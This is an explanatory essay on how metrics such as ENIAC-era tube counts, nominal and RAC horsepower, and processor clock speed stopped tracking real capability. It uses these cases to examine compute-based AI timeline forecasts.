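# When a New Technology Replaces the Metric Behind a Forecast: Past Cases and Compute-Based AI Timelines

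## What is a progress metric, and how can a new technology make it useless?

A progress metric is a number that people track over time as a stand-in for how capable a technology is. Forecasters often predict a technology's progress by extrapolating one such metric. They have used horsepower for engines, the number of vacuum tubes for early computers, and clock speed for later ones. For artificial intelligence (AI), they now often use the amount of computation that goes into a system. This method works as long as the metric and the capability change together. A new technology can break this relationship, and then even a correct forecast of the metric can mislead people about capability.

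A 1949 sentence in the American magazine *Popular Mechanics* is a good example. People usually quote it as a joke, shortened to say that future computers may weigh no more than 1.5 tons. The Centre for Computing History's *Computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons* gives the longer wording. The writer started from ENIAC, the US Army's 1946 electronic calculator, which had 18,000 vacuum tubes and weighed 30 tons, and expected that "computers in the future may have only 1,000 vacuum tubes" and weigh 1.5 tons. The museum defends this as a rational guess for its time, and a machine close to the description was running the next year. Still, a reader would have learned very little from the sentence about where computers were going.

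### What the tubes did

A vacuum tube is a sealed bulb in which a small voltage controls a larger current. That makes it an amplifier and also a switch with no moving parts. ENIAC's designers, at the University of Pennsylvania, used tubes to add, to route pulses around the machine and to remember numbers. A conducting tube can stand for one digit and a non-conducting tube for another, so a bank of tubes can hold a number, though at a high price. The Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL), the Army center that ran ENIAC, surveyed 84 American computing systems in the mid-1950s, and the survey's chapter on *Storage* puts the cost of ENIAC's 20-word memory at thousands of tubes. (A word is one number or instruction, as the machine handles it.)

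Tubes also burned out. ENIAC lost one roughly every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum, and someone then had to find the dead one among almost 18,000. In 1949, adding tubes to a given design made a more capable machine, but a new design that needed fewer tubes would produce less heat, take up less space and break down less often. The magazine's writer was hoping for this second kind of improvement.

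### Six machines compared

The table compares ENIAC with five later computers. The figures for ENIAC and EDVAC, the same university's next computer, come from the BRL survey's entry for *EDVAC* and the entries near it.

| Machine | First use | Tubes | Addition time (microseconds) | Fast memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENIAC | 1946 | 17,468 | 200 | 20 words |
| BINAC | 1949 | about 700 | – | 512 words |
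| SEAC | May 1950 | about 750 | 192 to 1,540 | 512 words |
| Pilot ACE | May 1950 | about 800 | about 64 at best | 128 words |
| EDVAC | 1952 | 3,563 | 864 on average | 1,024 words |
| AN/FSQ-7 (SAGE) | late 1950s | under 30,000 or about 60,000 | about 13 per instruction | 256 KB |

The addition times are only roughly comparable. ENIAC's leaves out the time to fetch a number from memory, while SEAC's and EDVAC's include it.

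Sources describe two computers with fewer than 1,000 tubes that were running in May 1950. The evidence for SEAC is first-hand. The National Bureau of Standards (1955), which built the machine, counted approximately 750 tubes and 10,500 germanium diodes in the version that began work that month. The British Pilot ACE had around 800 tubes and ran its first program on 10 May 1950, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Mercury Delay Line from the Pilot ACE*. It was a prototype and went into regular service only after modifications in 1951.

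BINAC is a weaker case. The figure of 700 tubes comes from a WikiChip list that also gives EDVAC 6,000, far from BRL's 3,563. *The Binac* (Auerbach, Eckert and colleagues, 1952), written by the machine's engineers, calls the number of tubes "comparatively large". BINAC had twin processors that checked each other, so 700 may be the count for one of them. SEAC and the Pilot ACE are enough to support the claim without BINAC.

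The predicted weight also proved roughly right. The SEAC entry in the later BRL survey (in the run of entries starting with BRL's *SCRIBE*, 1961) lists the central machine at 3,000 pounds, or exactly 1.5 American tons. That excludes a 1,500-pound air conditioner. The console, memories and auxiliary equipment needed nearly 1,400 square feet of floor.

The forecast missed how the engineers got there. They took most of the work away from tubes, rather than finding a way to do ENIAC's work with a few very good ones.

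Memory moved to the mercury delay line, which stored digits as sound. A crystal at one end of a column of mercury turns electrical pulses into sound, which travels slowly down the column. A crystal at the other end turns the sound back into pulses, and a circuit amplifies them and sends them round again. In the Pilot ACE, one long line held 32 words of 32 binary digits each, or 1,024 digits in all (Wilkinson, 1953, *The Pilot ACE*). A program that needed a particular word had to wait for it to come round, which is why EDVAC, with its much larger memory, took longer over an addition than ENIAC did.

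SEAC's builders used crystal diodes for logic. These are small pieces of germanium that let current through in one direction. Combinations of diodes can control whether a pulse passes, but they weaken it, so the builders kept tubes for amplification. BRL's 1961 entry lists 1,200 diodes and only 61 tubes in SEAC's arithmetic unit.

The transistor played almost no part in this. Bell Telephone Laboratories' engineers were still developing it while these machines were being designed, and the word dates only from mid-1948, as Schooley notes in a history of the SEAC project. In the mid-1950s BRL listed transistor counts for only two working systems, about 500 in one and 100 in the other, plus one machine at the model stage. By then tube counts in the survey ranged from about 100 to 28,759 and were a poor guide to what a machine could do. MANIAC-II, with about 2,500 tubes, had the best memory in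 the survey by a measure that combines size and speed. The RCA BIZMAC, a business system with more than eleven times as many tubes, scored about one-sixtieth as high.

Tube counts also rose in some computers. SEAC's owners kept adding to it, so it had about 1,300 tubes within three years and roughly 2,300 by 1961. The computers in SAGE, the American air-defense network, had far more. MITRE's *Computer* gives 60,000 tubes for each of the two AN/FSQ-7 machines in a SAGE center. O'Reilly's *Basic circuitry*, a chapter in a book on the machine, gives fewer than 30,000 for a single one, in which case 60,000 would be the total for the pair. On either figure, these were enormous tube computers, built after small ones had become possible. "1,000 tubes" fairly described one kind of computer in 1950 but was a poor guide to the future of computing.

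### Capability, metrics and the conversion rate

Five terms help explain what went wrong. Capability is what users want from a technology, such as work done or problems solved. An input metric measures what goes into the technology, such as tubes, weight or kilowatts. An output metric measures what the technology delivers, such as additions per second or firing tables per week. Substitution happens when one way of doing a job replaces another, as when mercury replaced tubes as memory. The conversion rate is the capability users get per unit of the metric.

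In *Checking Features*, Weik (1955) of BRL tried to use an input metric, the number of tubes, to estimate the price of a computer. The cost per tube came to roughly $200 for large systems and $100 for small ones, but Weik concluded that no such figure could be reasonably accurate. The survey's own prices work out to $43 a tube for ENIAC and $131 for EDVAC, though the same university built both. The number of tubes per kilowatt was more consistent, averaging 110 over forty systems, with the great majority between 50 and 150. A tube count could still give a rough idea of the electricity bill and the repair work after it had stopped being a useful measure of computing.

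Output metrics are easier to apply across different technologies. BRL's *Analysis and Trends* (1961) scores a memory by dividing its capacity in binary digits by the seconds it takes to reach one item, then taking the base-10 logarithm. Each extra point therefore means a tenfold gain. Early mechanical devices such as music boxes score 2 to 3, tube memories 5 to 6, cathode-ray tubes 9 to 10 and magnetic cores 9 to 12. The scale can cover all of them because it uses only capacity and access time, whatever the memory is made of.

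But an output metric still doesn't measure all of a computer's capability. ENIAC ranks above EDVAC on addition speed because, at the listed speeds, it needs a little over three minutes for one million additions and EDVAC needs about fourteen. The original ENIAC, however, took its instructions from switches and cables, and setting up a new problem could take many days. Someone with a new problem every week could lose far more time to setup than the eleven minutes saved on additions. SEAC and EDVAC held their programs in memory and could change them at electronic speed, which NIST's *Computer Development at the National Bureau of Standards* describes as a dramatic increase in the power of programming.

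### The growth identity

Write $C$ for capability, $M$ for the metric and $k$ for the conversion rate. Then

$$C = M \times k.$$

This is true by definition, since $k$ is just $C$ divided by $M$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the growth rates then add:

$$g_C = g_M + g_k.$$

Here each $g$ is a continuously compounded annual rate. Ordinary annual percentages can't be added in the same way, so the yearly growth factors have to be multiplied. If a metric grows 50% in a year and the conversion rate doubles, capability triples (1.5 × 2 = 3). That is a rise of 200%, whereas adding the percentages would give 150%.

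ENIAC and EDVAC provide a worked example, if fast memory is used as a proxy for capability. Between 1946 and 1952, the tube count fell by a factor of 4.9 while memory grew from 20 words to 1,024, a factor of 51. ENIAC had one word of fast memory for every 873 tubes, and EDVAC had one for every 3.5, so the conversion rate rose about 250-fold. This rise, which a tube count does not measure, accounted for all of the growth in memory. In annual rates, −0.265 for the metric plus 0.921 for the conversion rate equals 0.656 for memory.

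Whether the metric still works depends heavily on which capability it is supposed to stand for. ENIAC performed 0.29 additions per second per tube and EDVAC 0.32, so the ratio hardly changed. (ENIAC's figure is slightly too high because it excludes fetching from memory.) Over the same six years and for the same two machines, tube count was a decent guide to adding speed but a very poor one to memory, because the substitution had affected memory much more.

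The identity is always true, so the risk in a forecast comes entirely from what the forecaster assumes about $k$. A forecaster who extrapolates $M$ alone is assuming that $k$ stays constant. Fitting past capability against the metric works a little better, because the fit already includes any steady rise in $k$. The forecast still goes wrong when $k$ jumps or starts changing at a different rate.

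The identity also converts such surprises into years. Suppose capability must grow 1,000-fold to reach some milestone. If the metric grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and $k$ is constant, the wait is $\ln(1000)/0.5$, or 13.8 years. If $k$ also grows at 0.5, the wait halves. If capability otherwise grows at 0.5 a year, a single tenfold jump in $k$ brings the date forward by $\ln(10)/0.5$, or about 4.6 years. At a growth rate of 1.5, the same jump brings it forward by about a year and a half. A breakthrough of a given size therefore moves the date less in a field that is already growing quickly.

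### Three ways for a metric to fail

Sometimes a new technology sharply raises the conversion rate, so that the metric still measures something real but each unit of it delivers far more. This happened to memory per tube when delay lines arrived. A forecaster who keeps using the old rate will predict too late a date for the milestone. This kind of failure is probably the easiest to correct, because one good comparison between an old machine and a new one is enough to estimate the new rate.

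A metric can also stall while capability keeps rising for other reasons. On a small scale, the Pilot ACE programmers made programs run faster without a faster pulse rate. An instruction in a long delay line emerged once every 1,024 microseconds. If successive instructions were stored next to each other, the machine would miss the next one while carrying out the current one, then wait almost a full turn for it. The programmers spaced the instructions so that each emerged just as the machine was ready for it. In Wilkinson's example, this let a loop of twelve instructions finish in one turn of the line instead of twelve. Wilkinson estimated that subroutines ran four or five times as fast on average as on an ordinary machine with the same pulse rate, and the spacing required no more tubes. On a larger scale, processor clock speed levelled off in the 2000s while processors kept improving.

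A stall and a jump look the same in the algebra, because $k$ drives the progress in both. After a jump, the forecaster sees the familiar curve still climbing, but too slowly to account for the results. In a stall, the curve goes flat, which can lead the forecaster to conclude wrongly that progress has ended.

The third failure is that the metric has no meaning for the new technology. In April 1956 the Air Force accepted a computer that did its logic with small magnetic cores. BRL's *Computing System Descriptions* (1961) lists it with 15 vacuum tubes, an addition time of 90 microseconds and 2,000 words of storage on a magnetic drum. Dividing 2,000 by 15 gives 133 words per tube, a meaningless figure because the tubes did not store the words or do the sums. A small teaching computer called SPEC, in the same survey, had 279 transistors, 1,617 diodes and no tubes, so calculating its conversion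 rate would mean dividing by zero. Better data about tubes would not help. Counting transistors instead would still require working out how many transistors are worth one tube, which means comparing what the machines can do.

Two other problems look similar but have different causes. The first is gaming. Once a number earns people money or praise, they find ways to raise it without delivering more, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. If the Army had paid for computers by the tube, contractors would have added tubes they didn't need. Gaming needs no new technology, and it usually makes progress look faster than it is, whereas a substitution like the one SEAC's builders made hides real progress. The second problem is that a metric can reach its ceiling. A test with a top mark of 100% cannot separate two systems that both get everything right, even if they differ in other ways. A harder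 test fixes that, but the tube count had no ceiling, as SAGE showed, so counting higher would not have fixed it.

### The same terms for AI

The usual metric in AI forecasting is computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second and measures hardware speed. Training compute is the total number of operations developers use to train a model, that is, to set its internal values from data. Inference compute is the number of operations the trained model uses to answer or act. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation.

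All of these fit the identity. When $M$ is training compute, algorithmic progress is a large part of $g_k$, and some forecasters combine the two into a single quantity, effective compute. A FLOP is a more durable unit than a tube in one respect. It counts operations regardless of which part performs them, so its definition didn't have to change when transistors replaced tubes. But it is still an input metric, because users want the answer or the finished task, and the number of operations that takes depends on the method.

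## How did horsepower ratings lose touch with the power of engines?

Horsepower, like the FLOP, has a fixed definition. One horsepower is the power needed to lift 33,000 pounds by one foot in one minute, a figure that dates from 1783. Ratings diverged from engines' actual power because, for much of the nineteenth century, engineers calculated them from the size of the cylinder instead of measuring power. By the 1860s, a warship rated at 1,250 horsepower could deliver nearly 5,500.

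### Watt's formula

James Watt, the Scottish engineer who greatly improved the steam engine, sold engines to people who used horses and wanted to know how many an engine would replace. Tomlin's *Nominal Horse-Power* (1969) sets out Watt's arithmetic. A mill horse walked round a circle 24 feet across two and a half times a minute, pulling with a force of 180 pounds. Watt took pi as three, which made the distance 180 feet a minute and the work 32,400 foot-pounds a minute. (A foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound one foot.) The round figure of 33,000 followed a year later.

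The power of a steam engine comes from a similar sum. Steam presses on a piston, so the pressure times the piston's area gives the force. Multiplying the force by the distance the piston travels in a minute gives the work, and dividing by 33,000 gives horsepower. Anyone could measure the area, but the pressure inside a working cylinder changes during each stroke. Watt found by experiment that his engines averaged about 7 pounds per square inch, and that the piston moved at about 128 times the cube root of the stroke, in feet per minute. Putting these two values into the sum gives what engineers later called nominal horsepower:

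$$\text{NHP} = \frac{7 \times A \times 128\sqrt[3]{S}}{33{,}000}$$

Here $A$ is the piston's area in square inches and $S$ is the stroke in feet. The formula worked well for Watt's own engines. An 1885 textbook by John Bourne, reprinted in part in Paxman History's *Nominal Horsepower (NHP)*, gives Watt's estimates of the pressure as 6.8 pounds in a 4-horsepower engine and 6.94 pounds in a 100-horsepower engine.

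A cylinder 40 inches across with a 4-foot stroke has a piston area of 1,257 square inches, so a pressure of 7 pounds per square inch produces a force of about 8,800 pounds. The cube root of 4 is 1.587, which gives a speed of 203 feet a minute and a rating of about 54 nominal horsepower. If a later builder ran a cylinder of the same size at an average pressure of 21 pounds per square inch and a speed of 400 feet a minute, it would deliver about 320 horsepower, but its nominal rating would still be 54.

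The area appears in both calculations, so it cancels when one divides real power by nominal power. If $p$ is the true average pressure and $v$ the true piston speed, the conversion rate is

$$k = \frac{p}{7} \times \frac{v}{128\sqrt[3]{S}}.$$

In the example, the pressure has tripled and the speed has nearly doubled. These increases multiply, so each nominal horsepower corresponds to 5.9 real ones.

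### Measuring the pressure

Watt was already working on an instrument to find the pressure in a running engine. This instrument, the engine indicator, has a small cylinder that opens into the engine's cylinder. Steam pushes a small piston against a spring, and a pencil attached to the piston marks a sheet of paper wrapped around a drum. The drum turns back and forth in time with the engine, so the pencil draws a loop showing the pressure at each point of the stroke. An engineer can work out the average pressure from the loop.

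The trade magazine article Commercial Motor's *Mechanical Horse-Power* (1906) gives the formula for indicated horsepower:

$$\text{IHP} = \frac{2PLAN}{33{,}000}$$

$P$ is the measured average pressure, $L$ the stroke in feet, $A$ the area and $N$ the number of revolutions per minute. The factor of 2 accounts for steam pushing the piston in both directions. The formula has the same structure as Watt's, but the engineer measures the pressure and speed when testing the engine. Tomlin dates the improvement of the indicator to 1825–30, by which time the calculation was well established, so engineers had a good replacement for nominal horsepower very early.

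Indicated horsepower still overstates the power an engine can deliver, since some of it goes into moving the engine's own parts. Commercial Motor describes a stiff new motor that might show two or three indicated horsepower even though a person could stop it with a hand on the flywheel. Brake horsepower, which engineers measure at the shaft with a braking device, excludes the power lost to friction inside the engine.

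### Warships of the 1860s

HMS Warrior, the Royal Navy's first iron-hulled armoured warship, had an engine of 1,250 nominal horsepower. Warsop and Tomlin's *HMS 'Warrior' 1860 Marine Engineering* (1991) reports that the engine developed 5,468 indicated horsepower on trial on 17 October 1861. Tomlin's 1969 note gives 5,507, and the industrial history site Grace's Guide gives nearly 5,500, so the figure seems accurate to within about 1%. The table compares Warrior with five other British armoured ships of that decade.

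| Ship | Nominal horsepower | Indicated horsepower | Indicated per nominal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hector | 800 | 3,256 | 4.1 |
| Warrior | 1,250 | 5,468 | 4.4 |
| Agincourt | 1,350 | 6,867 | 5.1 |
| Bellerophon | 1,000 | 6,521 | 6.5 |
| Monarch | 1,100 | 7,842 | 7.1 |
| Penelope | 600 | 4,703 | 7.8 |

The ratio in the last column nearly doubles from top to bottom, so nobody could convert nominal horsepower to actual power by multiplying by a constant. The ratings even put some ships in the wrong order. Bellerophon was rated 20% below Warrior but produced 19% more power, and Penelope had three-quarters of Hector's rating but produced 44% more power. The ratio had been much lower in an earlier generation. HMS Dee, a paddle steamer of the 1830s, developed 272 indicated horsepower on a rating of 200.

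Naval engineers knew this and used a multiplier to convert nominal horsepower to indicated horsepower. According to Warsop and Tomlin, the usual values in 1860 were between 4 and 6. That range was reasonable for the fleet as a whole. Brown, in *Marine Engineering in the RN 1860-1905* (1993), puts the navy's 499 steamships at a total of 116,540 nominal horsepower, equivalent to about 540,000 indicated, a ratio of 4.6. An engineer who chose 5 for any one ship would have been within about 20% in most cases. A few years later, the same multiplier would have predicted 3,000 indicated horsepower for Penelope, which developed 4,703. By then designers were using higher ratios. *On the Relation of Form and Dimensions to Weight of Material*, a scientific paper on ironclads, allows 1,350 nominal and 9,450 indicated horsepower for one proposed ship, a ratio of 7.

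People outside the engine room had less help telling nominal horsepower from actual power. An undated sail plan in Royal Museums Greenwich's *'Warrior' (1860)* describes the ship as "1250 H.P.", without the word "nominal". A reader who took this as the engine's actual power would have underestimated it by a factor of more than four.

Nominal horsepower is a clear case of a metric that keeps its meaning while its conversion rate to actual power rises. Cylinder size still affected an engine's power in 1869, but each square inch of piston did far more work than it had in Watt's engines.

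The Admiralty also wanted speed and range, and measured power alone didn't determine either. With four of its ten boilers in use, Warrior made 11.04 knots on 1,988 indicated horsepower, against 14.35 knots at full power. Cutting the power by almost two-thirds reduced the speed by less than a quarter. Range also depended on fuel economy, which no kind of horsepower measures. In 1865 the navy sent three frigates from Plymouth towards Madeira, and all of them ran out of coal before arriving. Constance, whose compound engine expanded the steam in two stages, got within 30 miles, while the two with ordinary engines stopped 160 and 200 miles short. Brown reports that Constance burned 2.51 pounds of coal per indicated horsepower per hour and the others 3.17 and 3.64.

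### Attempts to repair the formula

The obvious fix was to replace Watt's two assumed values with better ones. The Admiralty began by using the engine's true piston speed, but the error in pressure remained because it kept Watt's figure of 7 pounds per square inch. Its formula reduces to the square of the cylinder's diameter times the piston speed, divided by 6,000.

According to Commercial Motor, Bourne raised the assumed pressure in Watt's formula to 21 pounds for high-pressure engines and left the rest unchanged. He later gave up on this approach. The 1885 text in Paxman History states that nobody had ever defined nominal horsepower for high-pressure engines, and that a definition would only add to the confusion.

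The Admiralty's ratings of 1860s warships don't show that it raised its assumed pressure, though Bourne's rule shows that people tried this fix elsewhere. Tomlin also infers that the Admiralty quietly raised the figure to 10 or 11 pounds, because the ratings seem too high for 7, but that inference looks mistaken. Warrior's rating implies about 11 pounds if the formula uses the area of one piston, but the engine had two cylinders. With both pistons, the implied pressure is about 5.6 pounds, below even Watt's figure.

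Lloyd's Register, which inspects and classifies merchant ships, needed a better rule than the Admiralty's because boiler pressures were rising. *Nominal Horsepower*, Crawley's letter replying to Tomlin, gives the Register's rule, which combines the boiler pressure, the diameter of the low-pressure piston, the stroke and the heating surface of the boiler. One constant changes at 160 pounds of pressure, and another depends on whether fans force air through the furnace. Compound engines needed another rule because their cylinders differ in size and work at different pressures. One version adds the squares of all the cylinder diameters and divides by 30, leaving out speed and pressure.

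The last fix was to measure the indicated horsepower and divide it by six. The table applies four of these rules to the 40-inch engine from the earlier example.

| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Watt: 7 pounds, calculated speed | 54 |
| Admiralty: 7 pounds, true speed | 107 |
| Bourne: 21 pounds, calculated speed | 162 |
| Indicated horsepower divided by six | 53 |
| Indicated horsepower itself | 320 |

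Dividing by six gives nearly the same figure as Watt's original answer, since this engine happens to deliver about six times its rating. But it also makes the rating useless for prediction, because an engineer must know the engine's real power before calculating the nominal figure.

John Scott Russell, a leading naval architect, tried to derive the ratio of real to nominal horsepower from physics instead. He calculated the work that a cubic foot of water does when it turns into steam and pushes back the atmosphere, and got a ratio of 1.815, less than half the ratio from Warrior's trial.

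### Why people kept using it

Nominal horsepower remained a fair guide to an engine's size, and many costs depend on size. Tomlin suggests that it helped people estimate construction costs, insurance rates and the number of engine-room staff. According to Crawley, Lloyd's Register based its survey and registration fees on it until the early twentieth century, and builders in some large centres made standard cylinders for each rating. Naval accountants also used it to work out upkeep. Warrior's machinery cost roughly £2½ a year per nominal horsepower, compared with nearly £6 for an older ship's engine in 1854. Indicated horsepower would have mixed up the engine's size with how hard the crew ran it.

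Habit also kept nominal horsepower in use, especially on farms. The Royal Agricultural Society of England adopted the measure in the 1840s so that farmers could compare engines with horses. Paxman, an engine maker in Colchester, warned customers in its 1913 catalogue that this was "an antiquated term and rather misleading", but still used it for some engines in its order book in the mid-1920s. Another maker, Garretts, also wanted buyers to look at brake horsepower, but had to compromise in its price lists because customers expected the old number. By then the rating could mislead a farmer badly. A single-cylinder traction engine gave 6 or 7 brake horsepower for each nominal horsepower, while a stationary Paxman engine rated at 16 nominal horsepower gave 35 brake horsepower, or just over 2 for each.

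### The British car tax

In 1910 Britain began taxing cars by horsepower, using a formula from the Royal Automobile Club (RAC). Grace's Guide's *RAC Horsepower* gives it as

$$\text{RAC hp} = \frac{D^2 n}{2.5}$$

where $D$ is the cylinder's diameter, or bore, in inches and $n$ is the number of cylinders. The 2.5 stands for a typical engine of the time, with an average pressure of 90 pounds per square inch and a piston speed of 1,000 feet a minute. In a four-stroke engine the burning gas pushes the piston on only one stroke in four, so it pushes over 250 feet a minute. That works out at $0.54D^2$ horsepower per cylinder before friction. The formula allows $0.4D^2$, which implies that about three-quarters of the power reaches the shaft.

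The formula gave a sensible estimate in 1910. The Ford Model T had four cylinders with a bore of 3.75 inches, so its rating was 22.5, and its engine produced about 20 horsepower. But like Watt's formula, it assumed the pressure and speed typical of engines when it was written. By 1924 the Austin Seven was making 10.5 brake horsepower on a rating of 7.8. In 1935 the Standard Flying Twelve, an ordinary family car, made 44 brake horsepower. Some manufacturers put both the rating and the actual horsepower in the car's name, as with the 1938 Alvis 12/70.

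The tax also changed engine design. From 1921 owners paid £1 a year for each RAC horsepower, rounded up, so the tax was £23 a year for a Model T and £8 for an Austin Seven. The formula included the bore but not the stroke, so a designer who made the bore 10% narrower cut the rating by 19%, and could keep the same cylinder volume by making the stroke 23% longer. British designers often did this. A longer stroke makes the piston travel further on every turn, which limits how fast the engine can safely run. Narrow cylinders also left little room for overhead valves, so the tax helped keep an older and less efficient valve layout in production.

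This was gaming, but because people wanted a low rating, it hid progress instead of exaggerating it. The tax classes also gave manufacturers a reason to stay at the same few numbers. Standard, for example, sold cars called "Ten" at various times between 1906 and 1961. Anyone who judged British engines by their tax ratings between the wars would have seen very little progress, so the car tax is closest to a metric that stalls while capability keeps rising.

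The government dropped the formula for new cars in 1947, persuaded that it was holding back British engine design. According to Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* (1965), a tax of £1 per 100 cubic centimetres of engine capacity lasted one year before a flat £10 replaced it, and in 1953 nearly all cars moved to a flat rate of £12 10s. Old cars rated below 7 horsepower still had a lower charge in 1965, and the magazine asked why. It suspected that officials had meant to help owners of the Austin Seven, which missed the concession because its rating was above 7.

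The US state of Missouri still uses the same formula for passenger-car fees. An electric car has no cylinders, so the formula can't produce a number for it, and the law assigns all electric cars to the bracket for 12 to 23 horsepower. Spain also taxes cars by horsepower, but it handles electric cars better by using the power the motor can still deliver after half an hour at full load.

### Engines without pistons

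The navy had the same problem with steam turbines, which it adopted for its largest ships in the early 1900s. A turbine turns a shaft directly and has no cylinder, so there is nowhere to attach an indicator. Brown therefore lists piston-engined ships by indicated horsepower and turbine ships by shaft horsepower. The change was easy because both kinds of engine turn a propeller shaft, so engineers could keep the unit and measure power at the shaft instead.

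A jet engine drives an aircraft without a propeller. It takes in air, heats it and throws it out backwards, and the reaction pushes the aircraft forwards. That push is the thrust. The power it gives the aircraft is thrust multiplied by speed. One mile an hour is 88 feet a minute, so with thrust in pounds and speed in miles per hour, Watt's 33,000 becomes 375:

$$\text{horsepower} = \frac{\text{thrust} \times \text{speed}}{375}$$

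An engine that gives 4,000 pounds of thrust at 400 miles an hour therefore supplies 4,267 horsepower. If the thrust stayed the same at 200 miles an hour, it would supply half as much. On a test stand it would supply none, although it would still burn fuel and push hard against its mountings. The fuel's energy would go into the hot gas behind the engine. A horsepower figure for a jet would mean nothing without a speed, so manufacturers rate these engines by thrust.

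The change also makes it hard to rank old engines against new ones. If a propeller passes on 80% of the power of a 1,000-horsepower piston engine, the aircraft gets 800 horsepower. A jet with 1,000 pounds of thrust, again assumed constant, delivers the same power at 300 miles an hour, less at lower speeds and more at higher ones. No fixed conversion rate between horsepower and pounds of thrust could therefore settle which engine is better. Horsepower is still a valid unit, but it can describe a jet engine only at a given speed. This comes close to the failure in which a metric has no meaning for the new technology.

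## Why did clock speed stop predicting processor performance?

Clock speed predicted a computer's performance well for about twenty years, until it nearly stopped rising around 2004. A processor's clock is a signal that switches on and off at a steady rate. On each cycle, every stage of the processor finishes a small step of work and passes on the result. Clock speed is the number of cycles per second, which is three billion for a 3 GHz processor.

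The amount of work in a cycle varies from one design to another. Engineers describe it by the average number of instructions per cycle (IPC), where an instruction is a single command such as an addition. With clock speed in megahertz (MHz, or millions of cycles per second), a processor's speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) is

$$\text{MIPS} = \text{MHz} \times \text{IPC}.$$

In the identity $C = M \times k$, clock speed is the metric $M$ and IPC is the conversion rate $k$.

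### How smaller transistors allowed faster clocks

Transistors in a processor form gates, which carry out simple logical operations. A gate takes time to switch because it has to charge the wires and transistors connected to it. A clock cycle must last long enough for a signal to pass through all the gates in one stage, so engineers can raise the clock speed by making the gates faster or putting fewer in each stage.

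In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor. The table follows the account in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), and $s$ is the shrinking factor, typically 1.4 for each generation of chips.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | When $s$ = 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions and voltage | $1/s$ | 0.71 |
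| Time for a gate to switch | $1/s$ | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch | $1/s^3$ | 0.36 |
| Power per gate | $1/s^2$ | 0.51 |
| Gates in a given area | $s^2$ | 1.96 |
| Power in a given area | 1 | 1 |

The energy of each switch is proportional to the capacitance (the charge needed to raise the voltage by a given amount) times the square of the voltage. When a chip's dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor of $s$, capacitance falls by $s$ because the wires are shorter, and the square of the voltage falls by $s^2$, so the energy falls by $s^3$. Each gate also switches $s$ times as often, so its power falls by only $s^2$. But $s^2$ times as many gates fit in the same area, so the power per area stays the same. Each generation, engineers could double the number of gates and run them 40% faster without producing more heat.

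Real chips never followed Dennard's rules exactly. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012) collected data on 790 processors in *CPU DB* and found that manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for years. When they lowered it, the voltage fell roughly with the square root of transistor size, more slowly than the rules required.

Designers also used pipelining to raise clock speeds faster than gates were improving. They divided each instruction into more and shorter stages, with several instructions at different stages at once, as on an assembly line. Intel's 80386 of the 1980s had two stages, while the 2004 Prescott version of the Pentium 4 had more than thirty. According to the National Research Council, a clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 standard gate delays at the end of the 1980s but 12 to 25 by 2003–04. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without such changes, the processors of 2012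 would have run at only about 500 MHz.

Long pipelines had drawbacks. When a program reaches a branch, a point where it can continue in more than one way, the processor guesses which way it will go and starts work on the instructions that follow. If the guess is wrong, the processor has to discard that work, and a longer pipeline means more work to discard. Faster switching also used more power. Power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold from the 80386 to the processors of 2005, though under Dennard's rules it would have stayed constant.

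### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Ideally no current would flow below that threshold, but electrons have a range of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to get through. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The National Research Council gives a rule of thumb of ten times more leakage for every 100 millivolts, or

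$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_{\text{th}}/100},$$

where $V_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold in millivolts. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, which made the leakage negligible. Lowering the threshold to 300 would multiply it by 100,000. Making the transistor smaller doesn't help, because the spread of energies depends on temperature. Refrigeration would reduce leakage, but in an ordinary office or home it costs more than it saves.

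By the time manufacturers reached the 90-nanometre generation, which included Prescott, leakage was a noticeable part of a chip's power use, so designers stopped lowering the threshold voltage. Lowering the supply voltage further would then have slowed the gates, because a gate's speed depends on the gap between the two voltages.

With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls by a factor of only $s$ instead of $s^3$. A gate that switches $s$ times as often then uses as much power as before, so twice as many gates in the same area produce twice the heat. Air cooling could remove about 130 watts from a chip, and the fastest processors were already close to that limit. If designers ran the gates at full speed without increasing total power, they could use only as many gates as before. Performance would then rise 1.4-fold per generation, compared with nearly threefold when both the number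 of gates and their speed increased.

### Albert Yu's forecasts

*The Future of Microprocessors* (Yu, 1996), by the head of Intel's microprocessor products, compared the company's 1989 forecasts with what had happened since and made new ones for 2006. The last row of the table divides MIPS by MHz.

| | 1989 forecast for 1996 | Actual in 1996 | 1996 forecast for 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors (millions) | 8 | 6 | 350 |
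| Clock speed (MHz) | 150 | 200 | 4,000 |
| MIPS | 100 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Instructions per cycle | 0.67 | 2 | 5 |

The 1989 forecast was too low by a factor of four, because clock speed was 1.33 times the forecast and IPC was three times the forecast (1.33 × 3 = 4). Someone who had known in 1989 that the clock would reach 200 MHz but kept the forecast's IPC would still have predicted only 133 MIPS. On a logarithmic scale, clock speed accounts for about a fifth of the error and IPC for the rest.

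The actual chip had a quarter fewer transistors than forecast, so the extra performance didn't come from adding transistors. Yu credits better compilers, the programs that translate software into instructions, and designs that could start several instructions at once. The chip's score on a standard benchmark was also four times the forecast, so the error wasn't only due to how Intel counted instructions.

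Yu expected clock speed to increase 20-fold and IPC 2.5-fold by 2006, for a 50-fold increase in performance. Intel's fastest new desktop processor that year, the Core 2 Extreme X6800, had 291 million transistors, 17% below the forecast, and a clock speed of 2,930 MHz, 27% below. Some Pentium 4s still on sale ran at 3,800 MHz, within 5% of Yu's figure, but they performed worse than the X6800 despite their higher clock speed.

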